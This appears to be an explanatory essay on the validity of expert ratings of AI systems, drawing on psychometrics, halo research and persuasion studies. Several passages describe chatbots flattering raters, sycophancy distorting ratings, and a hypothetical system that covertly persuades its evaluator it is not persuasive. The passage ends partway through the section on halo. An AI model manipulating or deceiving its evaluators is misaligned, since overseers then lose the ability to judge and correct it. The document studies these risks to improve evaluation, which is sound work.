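# Expert ratings of AI systems when the evaluator is influenced by the traits being rated

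## What it means to treat an expert's rating as a measurement

Companies and researchers often ask experts to rate how good an AI system is. Suppose a company has built two versions of a medical chatbot and can release only one. It hires a physician to ask each version the same 200 questions and score every answer for accuracy from 1 to 5. Version A averages 3.9 and version B averages 4.2, so the company releases B.

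In doing so, the company has treated the physician's scores as a measurement, much as a nurse treats a thermometer reading. It assumes that B scored higher because its answers were more accurate. That may be true, but B might also write more smoothly than A, sound more confident, or compliment the physician's questions, and any of these could raise her scores by 0.3 points even if B's answers were no more accurate. Unlike most instruments, the physician can be charmed by what she is measuring.

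Psychologists who build tests already have a vocabulary for this, and it carries over to AI with little change. The *construct* is the trait the company wants to measure, here factual accuracy. The *rater* is whoever assigns the rating, and an expert rater is someone the company picked for knowledge of the subject. *Reliability* is how far repeated ratings, or ratings by different raters, agree. *Validity* is how far differences in ratings reflect differences in the construct. *Contamination* is systematic influence on a rating from anything other than evidence about the construct. (Engineers also say "contamination" when test answers leak into a model's training data, which is a separate problem.)

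Much of the error in ratings is random noise. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites research on recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed their rating when they rated the same item again a short time later. This variation makes ratings less reliable, but if they go up about as often as down, averaging many of them removes most of it. Contamination shifts ratings in the same direction each time, so averaging doesn't remove it.

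### Ratings where no answer key exists

AI developers use human ratings at several stages of building a system. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, list fine-tuning data, preference data for reinforcement learning, labels of output quality, and data for training and aligning model judges, which are language models that rate in place of people. They also point out that school-testing companies employ large pools of career raters, while AI developers often hire a few people for a temporary project. When there are only a few raters, one who rates unusually has a larger effect on the results.

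Some experts compare outputs instead of scoring them. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, contains tasks for 44 occupations, built from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. According to the *GDPval* conference slides, it has 1,320 tasks, and experts choose the output they prefer and justify the choice in writing. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory*, they do this blind, without being told whose work they are judging.

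Other experts judge safety. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had six clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, some of whom were at risk of suicide. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 answers to mental health questions on eight five-point scales. Two scales covered potential harm. Another covered empathy, including warmth and compassion, and rating it is closer to judging character.

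Developers also use ratings to train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they collect people's preferences between a model's outputs, train a reward model to predict those preferences, and then adjust the original model until its outputs score well with the reward model. The adjusted model therefore learns to produce whatever raters rewarded by mistake.

A developer can check the answer to a sum or a multiple-choice question against an answer key. Care plans and legal briefs need human raters because two quite different ones may both be good, so there is no such key. Mental health is an extreme case, since no lab test can show whether a reply was good. Jafari and colleagues note that the same reply may help one user and harm another, that the consequences unfold over months or years, and that the rater sees only the text.

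Researchers also use ratings for things they could have checked. Elangovan and colleagues sampled 19 papers from leading medical journals and found that 9 measured factual correctness and completeness with Likert scales, which are graded scales of agreement or quality. Someone could instead split the factual part of an answer into separate claims and look up each one, and the result would be much harder to sway than an overall impression of correctness.

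### Three accounts of validity

In 1927 the psychologist Truman Kelley wrote that a test is valid if it measures what it purports to measure. Test theorists have since added a great deal to this definition, and their disagreements affect how we should explain what is wrong with a physician's ratings of an AI system that has flattered the physician.

Samuel Messick, of the American testing organisation Educational Testing Service, held that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and not to the test itself. On this view, the claim "B's answers are accurate" needs support, while the number 4.2 is neither valid nor invalid. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) names two main threats to such a claim. The assessment can be too narrow, as when the physician checks what the chatbot stated and ignores what it left out, or the scores can contain construct-irrelevant variance,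 meaning differences between scores that come from something outside the construct. Messick described part of this variance as "excess reliable variance". It is reliable in that, unlike noise, it recurs when the rating is repeated, and a second rater may well reproduce it.

Messick admitted that people often disagree about what counts as irrelevant. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it was part of "mathematical power", a broader construct that American mathematics teachers had adopted. Clear prose from a chatbot should likewise count toward a score for helpfulness but not toward one for factual accuracy. Anyone judging a rating therefore needs to state what it is for before calling an influence on it contamination.

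Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, approached validation as an argument that leads from a score to a decision. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, put Kane's four steps into plain words for medical educators, and they fit the chatbot case well:

1. Scoring: the physician's 4 captures how accurate that answer was.
2. Generalization: her scores on 200 questions stand for the whole range of questions in the test's domain.
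3. Extrapolation: accuracy in the test carries over to conversations with actual patients.
4. Decision: that accuracy is a sound basis for releasing version B.

The argument fails if any one step fails, however strong the others are. Cook and Hatala give the example of the blood test for prostate-specific antigen, which is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because it leads to needless biopsies and often to treatment that does not improve outcomes. In their scheme, agreement between raters is evidence for the generalization step but gives little support to the other three, including the first, where flattery distorts the rating.

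In the third account, from *The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004), a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the measurement outcomes. Borsboom argues in his dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, that correlation is too weak a standard. A test score correlates to some extent with almost everything, so every test would be valid for almost everything. He also argues that it makes no sense to say that a test measures an attitude while denying that attitudes exist.

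The company can test this by correcting the factual errors in B's answers without changing the style. If the physician's scores don't change, accuracy was not causing them. The existence condition is harder to meet for ratings of character. If a chatbot has no stable attribute that corresponds to the word "honesty", then ratings of its honesty measure nothing, however carefully the experts make them.

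On this account, however, validity is all or nothing. If accuracy has some causal effect on the scores, the scores are valid for accuracy even when flattery affects them just as much. Borsboom leaves the question of how well they measure accuracy to technical psychometrics. Messick treated validity as a judgment about how strongly an interpretation is supported. A company choosing between two chatbots needs to know how well the scores measure accuracy, so validity in the graded sense defined above is more useful. The causal account is still the better guide to what to ask about any rating, namely what would have had to be different for the number to be different.

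### Why agreement among experts does not prove validity

When there is no answer key, evaluators usually rely on agreement between experts. If several experts score the same answers independently and their scores match, they are probably seeing something real, but it may not be the construct the ratings are meant to measure.

A small model makes the point. Write the rating that rater $j$ gives to answer $i$ as

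$$R_{ij} = T_i + B_i + E_{ij}$$

where $T_i$ is the part that comes from the trait, $B_i$ is the part that comes from a bias all the raters share (a liking for confident prose, say), and $E_{ij}$ is the part peculiar to the individual rater. Assume that the three parts are uncorrelated and scale the total variance to 1. Let the trait account for 40% of it, the shared bias for 40% and the individual rater for 20%.

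Two experts' ratings share both the trait and the bias, so they correlate at $0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80$. A single rating shares only $T_i$ with the trait, so their covariance is 0.40. Dividing by the standard deviations, which are $\sqrt{0.40}$ for the trait and 1 for the rating, gives a correlation of $\sqrt{0.40}$, or about 0.63, so the ratings correlate more strongly with each other than with the trait.

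Other mixtures put this in proportion:

| Trait / shared bias / individual rater | Correlation between two raters | One rating with the trait | Mean of ten raters with the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 0% / 20% | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 40% / 40% / 20% | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 0% / 80% / 20% | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% / 0% / 50% | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

The first three panels all show agreement of 0.80, so someone who has only the ratings can't tell that one is excellent, one is mediocre and one is worthless. The panel in the last row has the lowest agreement, but even its single ratings are more accurate than those of the 40/40/20 panel. Its raters don't share the same errors, so the errors cancel out when ten raters pool their scores.

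Adding more experts to the 40/40/20 panel improves its accuracy only slightly. The mean of $n$ raters correlates with the trait at $\sqrt{0.40}/\sqrt{0.80 + 0.20/n}$, which rises from 0.63 for one rater toward a limit of 0.71. The mean ratings of two separate panels of ten would correlate with each other at 0.98, which would make a company overconfident in the results.

A shared bias matters when it varies between answers and favours one version. If all physicians rate every answer one point too high, versions A and B both gain a point and the company makes the same choice. Statistical models of severity, a rater's stable tendency to score lower than others do, won't detect a shared bias either, because they compare raters with one another. Feedback training makes the problem worse because a reward model learns whatever is predictable in the ratings, and in the 40/40/20 case half of the predictable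 part is bias.

A real panel's ratings don't show how much of their variance comes from each source, which makes the two mental health studies hard to interpret. Bentley and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Their clinicians reached 0.77, above the researchers' threshold of 0.70 for reliable agreement. The researchers then used the clinicians' consensus as the reference for a model judge, which agreed with it at 0.81. They present this as evidence of reliability, which is correct, but it is not evidence that the judge recognises a dangerous chatbot.

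The six clinicians worked for the same employer, went through the same training, filled in the same 30-item form and received feedback on their agreement between rounds. This may have helped them see danger more clearly, but it may also have taught them to overlook the same things, and alpha would rise in either case. The model judge used the same items and instructions. The clinicians did not know which chatbot they were rating, which removes one shared influence, but they still read its prose, which could have influenced them.

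Jafari and colleagues got the opposite result. Their psychiatrists were also blind to the model and had a 90-minute calibration session, but agreement on the eight scales ranged only from 0.087 to 0.295 (as intraclass correlations, where 1 is again perfect). If 0.295 is taken as the correlation between two raters, a single rating can correlate with a trait they are all measuring at no more than $\sqrt{0.295}$, about 0.54, even if the raters share no bias. A larger panel would not simply average the disagreement away, because raters differed in consistent directions, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews they described different clinical philosophies, which put safety, engagement with the patient or cultural context first. They may have been measuring three different constructs under one name, and if so, their average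 doesn't measure any of the three.

The two studies used different scales on different material, so their numbers cannot be used to rank the panels. The clinicians' detailed form may have resolved the kind of disagreement the psychiatrists showed, or it may only have hidden it by fixing in advance which clinical philosophy would count. More ratings from the same clinicians on the same form would not show which of these happened. That would require comparing the ratings with what happens to users, or with some other check that the clinicians' shared training could not have influenced.

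## When influence on the evaluator is evidence and when it is contamination

On the causal account of validity from Borsboom and colleagues, ratings measure a trait only if differences in the trait cause differences in the ratings. The trait can only do this by influencing the rater, just as a patient's body heat has to reach a thermometer to be measured. If a chatbot's accuracy had no effect on the physician rating it, her scores could not measure that accuracy. Any objection to the system's influence on the rater therefore has to be about how that influence affected the score, not the mere fact that it occurred.

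### Four routes from a system to a rating

Suppose the physician gives an answer 5 out of 5 for accuracy. At least four different things could have raised her score:

1. Inference: the chatbot recommended the right dose, and she recognised it as right.
2. General liking: the chatbot is witty, she has come to like it, and she now scores it higher on everything.
3. A change in the rater: its compliments put her in a good mood, or a long run of its answers altered her idea of what a good answer looks like.
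4. Outside information: someone told her that a famous laboratory built it.

Only inference is plainly evidence about accuracy, though the other routes may happen to track it. Famous laboratories probably do build more accurate chatbots, so a physician who rates a famous laboratory's chatbot higher may be closer to the truth than one who ignores the name. But whoever uses her rating usually knows the name too. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two suppliers and starts with even odds on which is more accurate. One supplier's reputation justifies odds of 4 to 1 in its favour, and the answers alone justify 3 to 1. If these are independent, the combined odds are 12 to 1, or 92%. A physician who includes reputation in her verdict will report 12 to 1. If the hospital then multiplies by 4 for reputation, it counts reputation twice and gets 48 to 1, or 98%. Her verdict was reasonable, but the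 hospital needed one based only on the answers.

A change in the rater can also be legitimate. A chatbot might cite a treatment guideline that the physician had never seen. She looks it up, finds that it is genuine, and from then on marks down answers that ignore it. This change in her standards is legitimate because she checked the reason for it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, makes a similar distinction for influence in general. Rational persuasion offers facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and succeeds only if these hold up under the person's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses the person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information.

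Misrepresentation can inflate a rating even when the evaluator reasons well. For example, a physician may score a chatbot's answer too high because she relies on a citation it invented. Whether to call this contamination is partly a question of terminology, but the remedy is to look up the citation, since hiding the chatbot's name or deleting its compliments would not expose the error.

### The counterfactual test

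To find out whether a route contaminates a rating, hold the construct fixed, block that one route, and ask whether the rating changes. Write the result as

$$D = R_{\text{open}} - R_{\text{blocked}}$$

where the two ratings are of material with the same accuracy. If $D$ is zero, that route made no difference. Otherwise $D$ is the route's effect in points.

In the earlier example, chatbot version A averaged 3.9 and version B averaged 4.2. An editor deletes every compliment from B's answers and leaves the medical content unchanged. A's answers contained no compliments. The company randomly assigns physicians to rate either B's original answers or the edited ones, because a physician who has seen one set can't judge the other with fresh eyes. If the edited answers average 4.0, then $D$ is 0.2, and two thirds of B's lead came from compliments. The remaining 0.1 could come from accuracy or from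 another route that nobody has blocked yet.

Blocking one route at a time can mislead. Suppose physicians add a point to any answer that seems friendly, and either a compliment or a warm tone is enough to make it seem so. If the answers have both, an editor who removes only the compliments or only the warm tone leaves the scores unchanged. Each test gives a $D$ of zero, yet removing both lowers the scores by a full point.

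It can also be hard to change an answer's tone without changing the quality being rated. An editor who deletes "I'm not certain, but" to make the tone neutral also changes the answer's accuracy, because a mistake is less wrong when it is hedged. The problem is worse for empathy, because warmth is part of what empathy means.

Akbulut and colleagues' results suggest that counting suspicious sentences is no substitute for an experiment that measures their influence. In conversations about public policy, their model used manipulative cues in 30.3% of its responses when they told it to, and in 8.8% when they gave it only a covert goal. Both versions changed people's minds more than static information cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Across their data, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of belief. A rating form that penalised a chatbot for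 each flattering phrase could be an equally poor measure of how much the flattery had influenced the rater.

### Can a rater measure a trait that moves her?

The case for saying no goes like this:

1. A rating validly measures a trait only if the trait affects it through evidence alone.
2. A trait that moves the rater affects her rating by some other route.
3. She cannot tell how much of her rating came by that route, so she cannot take it out.
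4. Nobody else can take it out either.
5. Therefore her rating does not validly measure the trait.

The opening premise is too strict if validity comes in degrees. Let $T$ be the true amount of the trait, and suppose that each unit of it also shifts the rating by $k$ units through some route other than evidence. Apart from a constant, the rating is then

$$R = T + kT = (1+k)\,T$$

If two systems' true levels of a trait differ by 2 points and $k$ is 0.5, their ratings differ by 3 points, so the rater exaggerates the gap but still puts the systems in the right order. If $k$ is −0.5, the gap shrinks to 1 point and the order is still right. At −1 the ratings are identical, and at −1.5 the system with more of the trait gets the lower rating. A trait can therefore strongly influence its own rating and still leave the ranking correct, as long as $k$ stays above −1. Sycophancy may lower its own rating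 enough to make the ranking wrong, since people often describe sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair", as The Transmitter reports.

Influence becomes contamination when one trait affects the rating of another. Suppose a physician adds 0.2 points to her accuracy rating for each point of charm. A chatbot with a true accuracy of 4 and a charm of 1 gets 4.2 for accuracy, while one with a true accuracy of 3.5 and a charm of 4 gets 4.3. Her charm ratings may be fine, but she has rated the less accurate chatbot as more accurate.

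The next premise depends on an ambiguity in the word "moves". A correct diagnosis that the physician had missed would also move her, and it should. The premise is true only of influence that bypasses her judgment of the evidence, and someone has to show that she was influenced in that way.

The premise about self-knowledge has much better support. Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, asked psychology students how strongly they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline children. Seven to eleven weeks later, the students read a one-sided text, stated their belief again, and tried to recall their original answer. Their answers were scored on a nine-point scale where low numbers meant firm belief on either side. Students who read a text against their own view moved from 2.23 to 4.02 on average, but recalled starting at 3.58. They therefore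 remembered moving 0.44 points, about a quarter of the actual 1.79. A second experiment gave almost the same fraction.

Some of this could be ordinary forgetting over the weeks. But students who read a text that agreed with them misremembered their starting point by much less, 0.42 points compared with 1.35, and in the analysis, how far each student's belief had changed accounted for the difference. The students were not experts, and Wolfe and Williams chose a topic on which they expected students to have weak commitments. A physician rating medical answers may hold firmer views about medicine, but she probably has weaker views about how trustworthy a particular chatbot is.

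AI systems can also influence people without their noticing. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes experiments with 2,582 participants in which an AI writing assistant suggested biased completions on contested issues. Participants' attitudes moved toward the assistant's position. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, most completely disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

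By comparing groups, the researchers in these experiments measured a shift that the participants denied. This also shows what is wrong with the claim that nobody else can remove the influence. The experiments do support a narrower conclusion, that a rater's assurance that a system did not sway her is weak evidence and someone else has to check.

### Correcting for a known distortion

If outsiders can measure a distortion in an evaluator's ratings, they can presumably subtract it. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy is still useful once its owner knows the error. By the same reasoning, a company that finds that an AI system's compliments add 0.2 points to its ratings can subtract 0.2 and keep using them.

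A contaminated rating can still be useful if we can correct it, but a correction works only while the distortion stays the same size, as with a bathroom scale that adds two kilos to everyone. Akbulut and colleagues found that their model's influence varied between finance, health and public policy, and 22 of 24 comparisons between participants in India and those in Britain or America showed a significant difference. A correction worked out on American physicians rating billing questions might therefore be badly wrong for Indian physicians rating cancer advice. Chatbots also change. If a developer trains a new version on the physicians' ratings, it may flatter more, or in a way that the old correction doesn't cover.

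Asking raters to correct themselves is even less promising. Econlib (2010) quotes a 1994 review by the psychologists Wilson and Brekke, who called this kind of unwanted influence "mental contamination." In some of the studies they reviewed, making people aware of a bias removed it, but in others people adjusted too little. Research on AI is also mixed. Warning people about the biased writing assistant, whether before or after they used it, did not change how far their attitudes shifted. But *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that a model was less persuasive when people were warned that it was politically biased. A rater who knows about a bias still has to guess its size, and may correct too much or too little.

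### Charm and other response-dependent traits

For some traits, trying to remove the rater's reaction seems confused. A *response-dependent trait*, such as charm, consists in the reactions it produces in people. If a chatbot delights nearly everyone who talks to it, then it is charming, whereas a chatbot that everyone believes may still be inaccurate. So when an evaluator reports that a system charmed her, her reaction is the evidence, and correcting for it would discard what the rating should record.

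This objection is right, but it applies less widely than it seems to. Calling a chatbot charming is a claim about how people in general react to it. An evaluator who was charmed by it can report only one person's reaction on one occasion, which is a sample of one. Suppose that people's reactions to a chatbot on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2, and that two chatbots have true averages of 6 and 7. If the reactions are independent and roughly normal, a single evaluator will prefer the less charming chatbot about 36% of the time. Averaging the reactions of 100 people reduces the chance of ranking the two chatbots wrongly to about 1 in 5,000.

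Expertise doesn't help much here. A psychologist may be able to explain why a chatbot is charming, but her own delight is only one data point, like anyone else's, and long experience with chatbots may make her unrepresentative of the public. A company that wants to know whether its chatbot will charm teenagers should ask teenagers.

A good mood that the chatbot caused contaminates a rating of its accuracy, but it is part of the construct when the evaluator is rating charm. Other influences can still contaminate a charm rating. If the evaluator was already cheerful, or if someone had told her that everybody loves this chatbot, her delight partly came from something else. The counterfactual test again applies, this time by checking whether she would still be delighted if the chatbot behaved the same way but she hadn't heard that everybody loves it.

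The communication researcher O'Keefe argues that defining messages by their effects impedes progress in understanding persuasion, and that researchers should define them by their intrinsic features. This is also a reason not to define traits by their effects. If a charming chatbot is one that charms people, charm cannot explain why people like it. To explain the reaction, a researcher has to describe what the chatbot does (remembers names, makes jokes, asks questions back) and test which of these behaviors produces it. That is good advice for research into causes, but a company that only wants to know whether people will enjoy its product can measure the enjoyment directly.

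### What therapists learn from their own reactions

Psychotherapists have argued for over a century about whether their reactions to a patient are a nuisance or a source of information. Sigmund Freud introduced the term *countertransference* in 1909 for Carl Jung's emotional difficulties with a patient, and treated it as an obstacle to overcome. According to *Clinicians’ Emotional Reactions toward Patients with Depressive Symptoms in Mood Disorders*, papers by Heinrich Racker and Paula Heimann from the late 1940s onward gradually led therapists to accept it as a tool. A therapist who notices that she is bored or oddly protective may have learned something about how the patient affects people. If this reasoning is sound, an expert who examines a chatbot, as a psychiatrist has done with Anthropic's model Claude, could treat her feelings about it as evidence.

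Therapists' reactions appear to carry information about their patients. Cuevas Iñiguez and Molina Lietor (2021), in *Personality disorders and therapist countertransference*, reviewed papers from 2015 to 2020 and found that particular disorders were associated with particular reactions. Therapists tended to feel helpless, overwhelmed and overinvolved with patients who had borderline personality disorder, and disengaged from those with narcissistic personality disorder. But they also felt disengaged from patients with schizotypal personality disorder and helpless with schizoid patients, so a therapist's reaction can narrow down the possible diagnoses but can't identify which one is correct.

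Some of the correlation may also come from therapists' knowledge of the diagnosis rather than from the patient. In *Associations between countertransference reactions towards patients with borderline personality disorder* (Bhola and Mehrotra, 2021), 117 psychotherapists reported their reactions to a representative patient who they knew had that diagnosis. Better evidence would link reactions to something the therapist did not know. *Psychotherapists’ emotional reactions to patients’ personality trait in personality disorder treatment settings* cites research in which patients who dropped out of treatment had evoked more negative reactions than those who stayed. This finding is also ambiguous, because a therapist's dislike might have driven the patients away.

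Modern therapists generally see the reaction as something that both people create, which limits what one evaluator can conclude. If $F_{ij}$ is how evaluator $j$ feels after talking to system $i$, then

$$F_{ij} = S_i + G_j + I_{ij}$$

where $S_i$ is what the system evokes in people generally, $G_j$ is how the evaluator usually feels with such systems, and $I_{ij}$ is peculiar to the pair. One evaluator and one system supply one number for three unknowns. Suppose a psychiatrist reports unease of 6 out of 10 after talking to a chatbot. If she averages 6 with every chatbot, she has learned nothing about this one. If she averages 2, and four colleagues who haven't compared notes with her also come away about 4 points above their own averages, the chatbot is probably responsible.

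That would establish how the chatbot affects psychiatrists, but inferring anything about its inner workings from their unease takes a further step. When therapists make the corresponding inference about a patient, they can compare their reactions with the patient's history, relationships and later course, and with those of thousands of earlier patients. Nobody has a comparable record linking an evaluator's boredom or tenderness to the inner workings of language models. Developers also train chatbots on human feedback, so warmth toward a chatbot may mainly be evidence that the training worked.

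### Asking people whether a system persuaded them

People often do not know whether their beliefs have changed, as Wolfe and Williams's students didn't, so their ratings of how persuasive they found something may not show how much it persuaded them. Much of the research on language models relies on such ratings, according to *I understand your perspective* (2026). They seem a natural measure because persuasiveness, like charm, looks response-dependent. But people can rate charm more reliably, because they usually know whether they are enjoying themselves.

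The usual defence of asking people for ratings comes from health campaigns, whose designers test advertisements this way. A meta-analysis, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness* (2007), found an average correlation of 0.41 between perceived and actual effectiveness across 40 cases, and concluded that perceived effectiveness is valuable when actual effectiveness is hard to measure. The correlation shows that people who rate a message highly tend to be the ones who change. It doesn't show whether messages with higher ratings are more effective, which is what the designers need to know.

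Those two relationships can even run in opposite directions. Suppose that six people each talk to one of two chatbots, rate how persuasive it was, and have their change of belief measured:

| | Perceived persuasiveness | Actual change of belief |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X, three people | 3, 5, 7 (mean 5) | 1, 3, 5 (mean 3) |
| Chatbot Y, three people | 2, 4, 6 (mean 4) | 2, 4, 6 (mean 4) |

Across the six people, perceived and actual persuasion correlate at 0.83. But chatbot X has the higher ratings, even though chatbot Y changed people's beliefs more. A company that relied on the ratings would wrongly conclude that X is more persuasive.

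Researchers have compared messages' ratings with their actual persuasiveness. In 151 pairs of messages, the higher-rated message was more persuasive only 58% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between messages' ranks on the two measures was −0.05. One plausible explanation is that the ratings mostly reflect the people giving them. For example, a smoker who has already decided to quit finds an anti-smoking advertisement convincing and then quits, but would have quit without it.

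Experts do not seem to avoid this influence by predicting other people's reactions instead of reporting their own. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024), political professionals were no better than members of the public at predicting which of 172 campaign messages would persuade people.

Ratings of language models show similar gaps. In the debates between people and a model in *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), the model's logical appeals changed people's stance 50% of the time, but people rated them persuasive only 34% of the time. They rated personal stories highest. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* found that people given a strong warning about bias rated the model 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive. Some of that drop probably reflects a real loss of persuasion, but people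 who have just heard that a model is biased also have a reason not to admit that it convinced them.

Replacing the people with a model judge doesn't solve the problem. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) asked language models to judge replies from an online forum where people state whether a reply changed their view. The models' agreement with those statements, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.079 and 0.178, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The statements were self-reports, so even perfect agreement would have shown only that models can predict what people say about their own minds.

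Measuring people's beliefs before and after a conversation is better than asking whether they were persuaded, because it doesn't rely on them noticing the influence. Akbulut and colleagues had 10,101 participants in nine studies rate a belief from 0 to 100, then either talk with a model or read information cards, then rate the belief again. The researchers compared how often beliefs changed in each group. Participants also made decisions involving money, which people are less likely to make just to be polite. The cards also argued for one side, so the comparison shows how much more persuasive the model was than one-sided reading, not its total persuasive effect.

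### A system that persuades its judge that it is not persuasive

Suppose an expert talks to a system for an hour and reports that it is not especially persuasive. Either she is right, or the system is persuasive enough to have convinced her of that. In the second case, $k$ is below −1 and the trait lowers its own rating.

The strength of her verdict as evidence depends on how often she would give it to each kind of system. Suppose that 10% of systems are skilled at concealed persuasion and that she would call 90% of the ordinary ones unpersuasive. If she would say the same of 60% of the concealed persuaders, her verdict lowers the probability that she is facing one from 10% to about 7%. At 90%, the probability stays at 10%, so her verdict provides no evidence either way. At 99%, the probability rises slightly, to about 11%. Asking her how sure she is would not help, because her confidence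 came from the same conversation.

Nobody has shown a system doing this to an expert evaluator, but studies have found some of the conditions for it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested chatbots that promoted sponsored products. About 18% of people detected the persuasion, and only 9.5% did when the researchers told the model to hide its intent. Even with explicit warnings and prominent labels, only about 35% detected it. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), which studied spoken conversations with models that took a side, found that users' satisfaction may mask the influence on them.

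Measuring participants' beliefs before and after they talk to a system, and comparing them with a control group, avoids much of the problem of evaluators being influenced by the system they rate. A system may convince every participant that it had no effect on them, but if it changed their beliefs, they will differ from people who never spoke to it. The analyst who compares the groups doesn't need to talk to the system. This method can still miss changes in beliefs that nobody asked about, or the influence of a system that recognises the test and holds back.

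Concealing an attempt to persuade also seems to have drawbacks. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment in which 3,160 people used a chatbot platform that covertly promoted political positions to some of them for eight weeks. This had little effect on their political views, but they were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the platform was trying to persuade them, a difference of 0.128 standard deviations that was barely statistically significant. Users of the biased writing assistant, by contrast, were influenced without noticing. The researchers kept their stealth treatment restrained, and political views may be harder to shift than an evaluator's opinion of a chatbot she started using an hour ago.

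## Halo: when ratings of separate traits move together

A physician who has come to like a witty chatbot may also score it higher for accuracy. Edward Thorndike described this kind of spillover in a 1920 study of army officers who had rated their men on physique, intelligence, leadership and character. An officer who rated a man highly on one quality tended to rate him highly on the rest. For three of the officers, ratings of physique correlated on average at 0.31 with ratings of intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character. Thorndike called the correlations "too high and too even". Strong men may make slightly better leaders, but it would be odd if physique were really related to intelligence about as closely as to character. He concluded that each officer had formed a view of the man as generally good or generally poor, and that this view had influenced all the separate ratings.

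Thorndike named the pattern *halo*, and the word now covers any tendency for ratings of separate traits to move together. Some of this is *true halo*, which occurs when the traits are actually correlated. The rest is *illusory halo*, which comes from the rater, and only this part contaminates the ratings. Thorndike's correlations reflect both in unknown proportions.

### The warm instructor and the cold one

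In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) tested whether liking someone changes other judgments of that person. They showed 118 psychology students at the University of Michigan a seven-minute filmed interview with a Belgian instructor who spoke English with a fairly strong accent. Half saw him play a warm teacher who enjoyed class discussion, and the other half saw him play a cold one who allowed little discussion and gave weekly quizzes because he didn't trust students to do the reading.

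On an eight-point scale, students who saw the warm version rated their liking for him at 5.48 on average, and those who saw the cold version rated it at 3.18. Both groups also rated his physical appearance, mannerisms and accent on a scale from "extremely appealing" to "extremely irritating". Most of the warm group found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most of the cold group found them irritating. The warm group split about evenly on his accent, but the great majority of the cold group found it irritating.

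The teacher may have smiled more when he was acting warm, which could have made him look better. To check, Nisbett and Wilson showed the films without sound to another 34 students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both versions. The original difference in those ratings must therefore have come from the soundtrack. Silent films can't show whether he also softened his accent, so the accent result is the least secure of the three.

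The researchers asked some of the original students whether their liking for the instructor had affected their other ratings, and most said no. They asked others whether his appearance, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him. Students who had seen the cold version said these things had made them like him less, when the influence had mainly run the other way. In interviews afterwards, most students stuck to their denials, some heatedly. Nisbett and Wilson advised anyone writing rules on blind review to distrust even honest people's assurances that they can judge independently.

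Their experiment is better evidence about self-knowledge than about errors in rating. The students rated how appealing they found the accent, which is a response-dependent trait, and an accent may really grate more when you dislike the speaker. The students could have reported their reactions accurately even though they were wrong about the cause. Ratings of accuracy are different, because liking a chatbot doesn't change whether the dose it gives is correct. Nisbett and Wilson cite an experiment by Landy and Sigall (1974) that comes closer to this case. Male students rated an essay higher if they thought an attractive woman had written it than if they thought an unattractive woman had, especially when the essay was poor.

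Halo doesn't always appear. In *Perceptions of Academic Malpractice are not Always Biased by Halo Effects*, attractive faces did not sway participants' judgments of academic misconduct, although participants saw only a photograph and a short story, and neither was on the screen when they answered. Mood may be one reason halo varies. Forgas (2011), in *She just doesn't look like a philosopher. . .?*, had 246 people recall a happy or sad event before they read a philosophical essay and judged its author. Good moods increased the halo effect and bad moods eliminated it. A chatbot that cheers up its evaluator might therefore benefit both because she likes it and because her good mood makes her rely more on irrelevant impressions.

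Warning raters about halo beforehand did not prevent it in a 1981 follow-up to the instructor experiment, Wetzel, Wilson and Kort's *The Halo Effect Revisited: Forewarned Is Not Forearmed*. Warnings seem to work better against arguments. Wood and Quinn's *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (2003) combined the research on telling people that someone is about to try to persuade them. People who had been warned tended to bolster their own views and resist the persuasive message once it arrived. One likely reason for the difference is that they knew what to argue against, whereas a physician who has heard about halo has no claim to rebut.

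### General impression, salient feature, or confusion between criteria

The organisational psychologists Fisicaro and Lance described three mechanisms that could produce illusory halo. Suppose a physician rates a chatbot for accuracy, honesty and empathy.

An evaluator might form a general impression of a chatbot in the first ten minutes, and every later rating might then drift toward that impression. If she likes the chatbot, she gives it a 4 on all three scales where it deserved a 3.

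Alternatively, one salient feature might influence her ratings of other traits. If the chatbot writes with unusual sympathy, she might infer that it is also honest and careful. Similarly, after catching a single invented reference, she might mark the chatbot down for empathy too.

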